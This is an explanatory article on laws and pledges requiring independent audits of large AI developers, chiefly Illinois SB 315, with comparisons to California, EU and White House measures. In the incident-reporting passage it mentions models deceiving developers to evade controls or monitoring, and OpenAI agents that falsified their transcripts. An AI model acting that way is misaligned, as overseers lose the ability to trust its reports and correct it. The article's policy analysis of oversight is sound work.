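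Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill, SB 315, passed the state's House by 110 votes to 0 and its Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires annual audits of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

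The federal government has so far chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. The accord, which has no legal force, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

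| Rule | Who chooses and pays the auditor | What the auditor may see | Who receives the report | Penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | The developer; the state and the public get a redacted copy | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| California SB 53 | No audit required | No audit required | No audit required | Civil penalty for breaking the law |
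| EU code of practice (risk management) | The developer decides who does the assessment | Depends on how the developer organises the assessment | The board or an equivalent body | The developer could lose the presumption that it complies with the AI Act |
| White House accord | The companies agreed to have an outside auditor | No legal right of access | No legal duty to give it to anyone | None |

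### What an Illinois auditor would check

The Illinois auditor has to assess the developer's internal controls in detail and report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the act's rules on safety frameworks. The developer writes the framework itself. The act lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and risks from internal use, but sets no maximum level of risk. A company could therefore pass the audit by writing a framework that commits it to very little and then following it.

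Critics of compulsory audits often worry that auditors will end up checking paperwork, and this part of the act gives them good reason to. Brundage and colleagues share this worry, noting that existing laws contain few substantive safety standards and that companies tend to aim for whatever an auditor measures. They propose keeping audit goals general, updating the methods often and creating a body to inspect the auditors. They would model this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Illinois has not created an equivalent for AI.

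The act may still lead to more than a paperwork check. The section that auditors must examine also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. On a literal reading, the auditor must consider whether the developer's published claims about risk are true, as well as whether it published them on time. The amount of testing involved will depend on how auditors and the state's Attorney General interpret this requirement.

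An auditor could use these powers to check the claim about internal use only if the framework limits internal use clearly enough to test. The developer must also send the state a summary of its own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Until the annual audit, the state would have only the developer's word that the summary was accurate.

The penalty for false statements has some gaps. It does not apply to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely repeats a false claim by the safety team, much as Witness A did for MI5, could rely on that exception unless a reasonable person would have checked. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller developers, but only large ones face the penalty. A first fine of $1 million would be less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest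 company that counts as large.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. Most of these incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring also counts, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The OpenAI agents that falsified their transcripts might have met this definition, but OpenAI would have been the first to decide whether they did.

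### Auditors who depend on their clients

An Illinois developer chooses its auditor, pays the fee and can hire a different firm the following year. The Illinois General Assembly prohibited the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. But an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to avoid upsetting the developer.

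Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors in this position can end up approving whatever they review, and give financial auditing before the 2008 crisis as an example. They would require auditors to disclose conflicts of interest and separate audits from consulting, and would require a waiting period before people move between an auditor and a company it audits. They would also limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. Other professions often set this limit at 10% or 15% of fees, but such a limit may be difficult to apply when there are so few large AI developers.

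At AAL-3, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit. The suggested funding sources are insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, or the developers' business customers. The proposal does not choose between them because there is little evidence about how well each works. Insurers have a good reason to want accurate audits, since underestimating a risk costs them money. That incentive is weaker for the worst disasters because an insurer's loss is capped at the policy limit.

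Even if someone else paid them, auditors would still depend on the developer for access, which worried METR even though it charged OpenAI no fee. Illinois partly solves this by requiring developers to give access to the auditors they have hired. The state could remove the remaining dependence by assigning each developer an auditor from a list of qualified firms and paying the auditor from a common fund.

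### Protecting secrets during an audit

Anthropic and others raised concerns about the Illinois bill. Lawmakers responded with amendments on auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of proprietary information, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Under the final act, developers can require auditors to work on company premises and sign confidentiality agreements, and can bar them from taking away copies or notes.

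These restrictions reduce the risk of a leak, but strict ones could undermine the audit. Nobody could reconstruct an analysis as long as METR and Redwood's from memory, and another auditor would struggle to check the conclusions if the first could keep none of the evidence.

Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers. They suggest dividing sensitive material among different auditors, or letting auditors analyse records on monitored computers without taking the records away. Some software can protect both sides by hiding the developer's model from the auditor and the auditor's tests from the developer. As of January 2026, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried such software only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

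Redactions create a further problem. The developer must give the state and the public a redacted copy of the auditor's report, and describe what kind of information it removed and why. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact secrets. The act exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so lawmakers apparently expected officials to obtain some, but officials have no clear right to demand one. A public version can omit the facts that matter most, as the High Court found when it compared the two versions of the Jones report on MI5.

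### Finding enough qualified auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time for organisations that specialise in evaluating advanced AI. At the time, METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Many other experts own shares in the companies they would audit. If a law required more audits than these people could do properly, some auditors would probably do less thorough work.

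Under the proposal, accounting and security firms would share the work with AI specialists, and universities would supply researchers who have most of the technical skills. Experts who own shares in a developer could do narrow technical tasks but not lead its audit. These measures might provide enough auditors for Illinois, where few companies are likely to meet the revenue threshold and the first audits are not due until 2028. An AAL-3 audit, which occupies several teams for years, would need far more people.

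California has started by regulating AI auditors. The governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and signed AB 1405 the same day. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes the law as a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations", which will assess AI systems from January. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

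Under a voluntary scheme, a developer's claim is checked only if someone commissions a check, and the least careful companies have the least reason to commission one. The scheme could still help other states by building a supply of approved auditors. Virginia had already enacted a licensing scheme for such auditors in April, according to LegiList's *HB 797* (2026), although McNerney's office calls SB 813 the first law of its kind in the nation.

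Incentives that a state attaches to a voluntary audit can also make it less safe. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an early version of the bill offered immunity from civil claims for harm caused by AI that a designated private body had certified. This would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in return for shallow audits by unqualified people. One of these writers works for Fathom, which the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names as the source of the bill.

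### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to go beyond occasional outside reviews. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this regardless of what others did, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

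An evaluator who works inside a company for months could check claims that a visiting auditor would have to accept. The evaluator could test a claim about how the company uses a model internally by watching researchers run it, learning which projects are missing from the official list and returning to a log when something looks odd. Repeated access can change the findings, as it did when METR and Redwood visited OpenAI a third time.

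A company that invites evaluators in can ask them to leave. Over several months, the evaluators might also grow close to the staff they assess, as MI5's internal investigators seem to have done. An embedded evaluator would be much more useful with a fixed contract, direct access to logs and a right to publish findings without the company's approval. Companies could also replace evaluators regularly, although each new one would need time to learn how the company works.

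The White House accord covers more companies than these two pledges, but nobody can enforce it in court. If a signatory limited its auditor to a few documents, or dismissed the auditor after a critical report, the main consequence for the company would be damage to its reputation and its relations with the White House.

The accord probably cannot replace the Illinois audit either, because it is voluntary and does not require any audits. The Illinois General Assembly allows developers to follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's rules, but only if it requires independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois.
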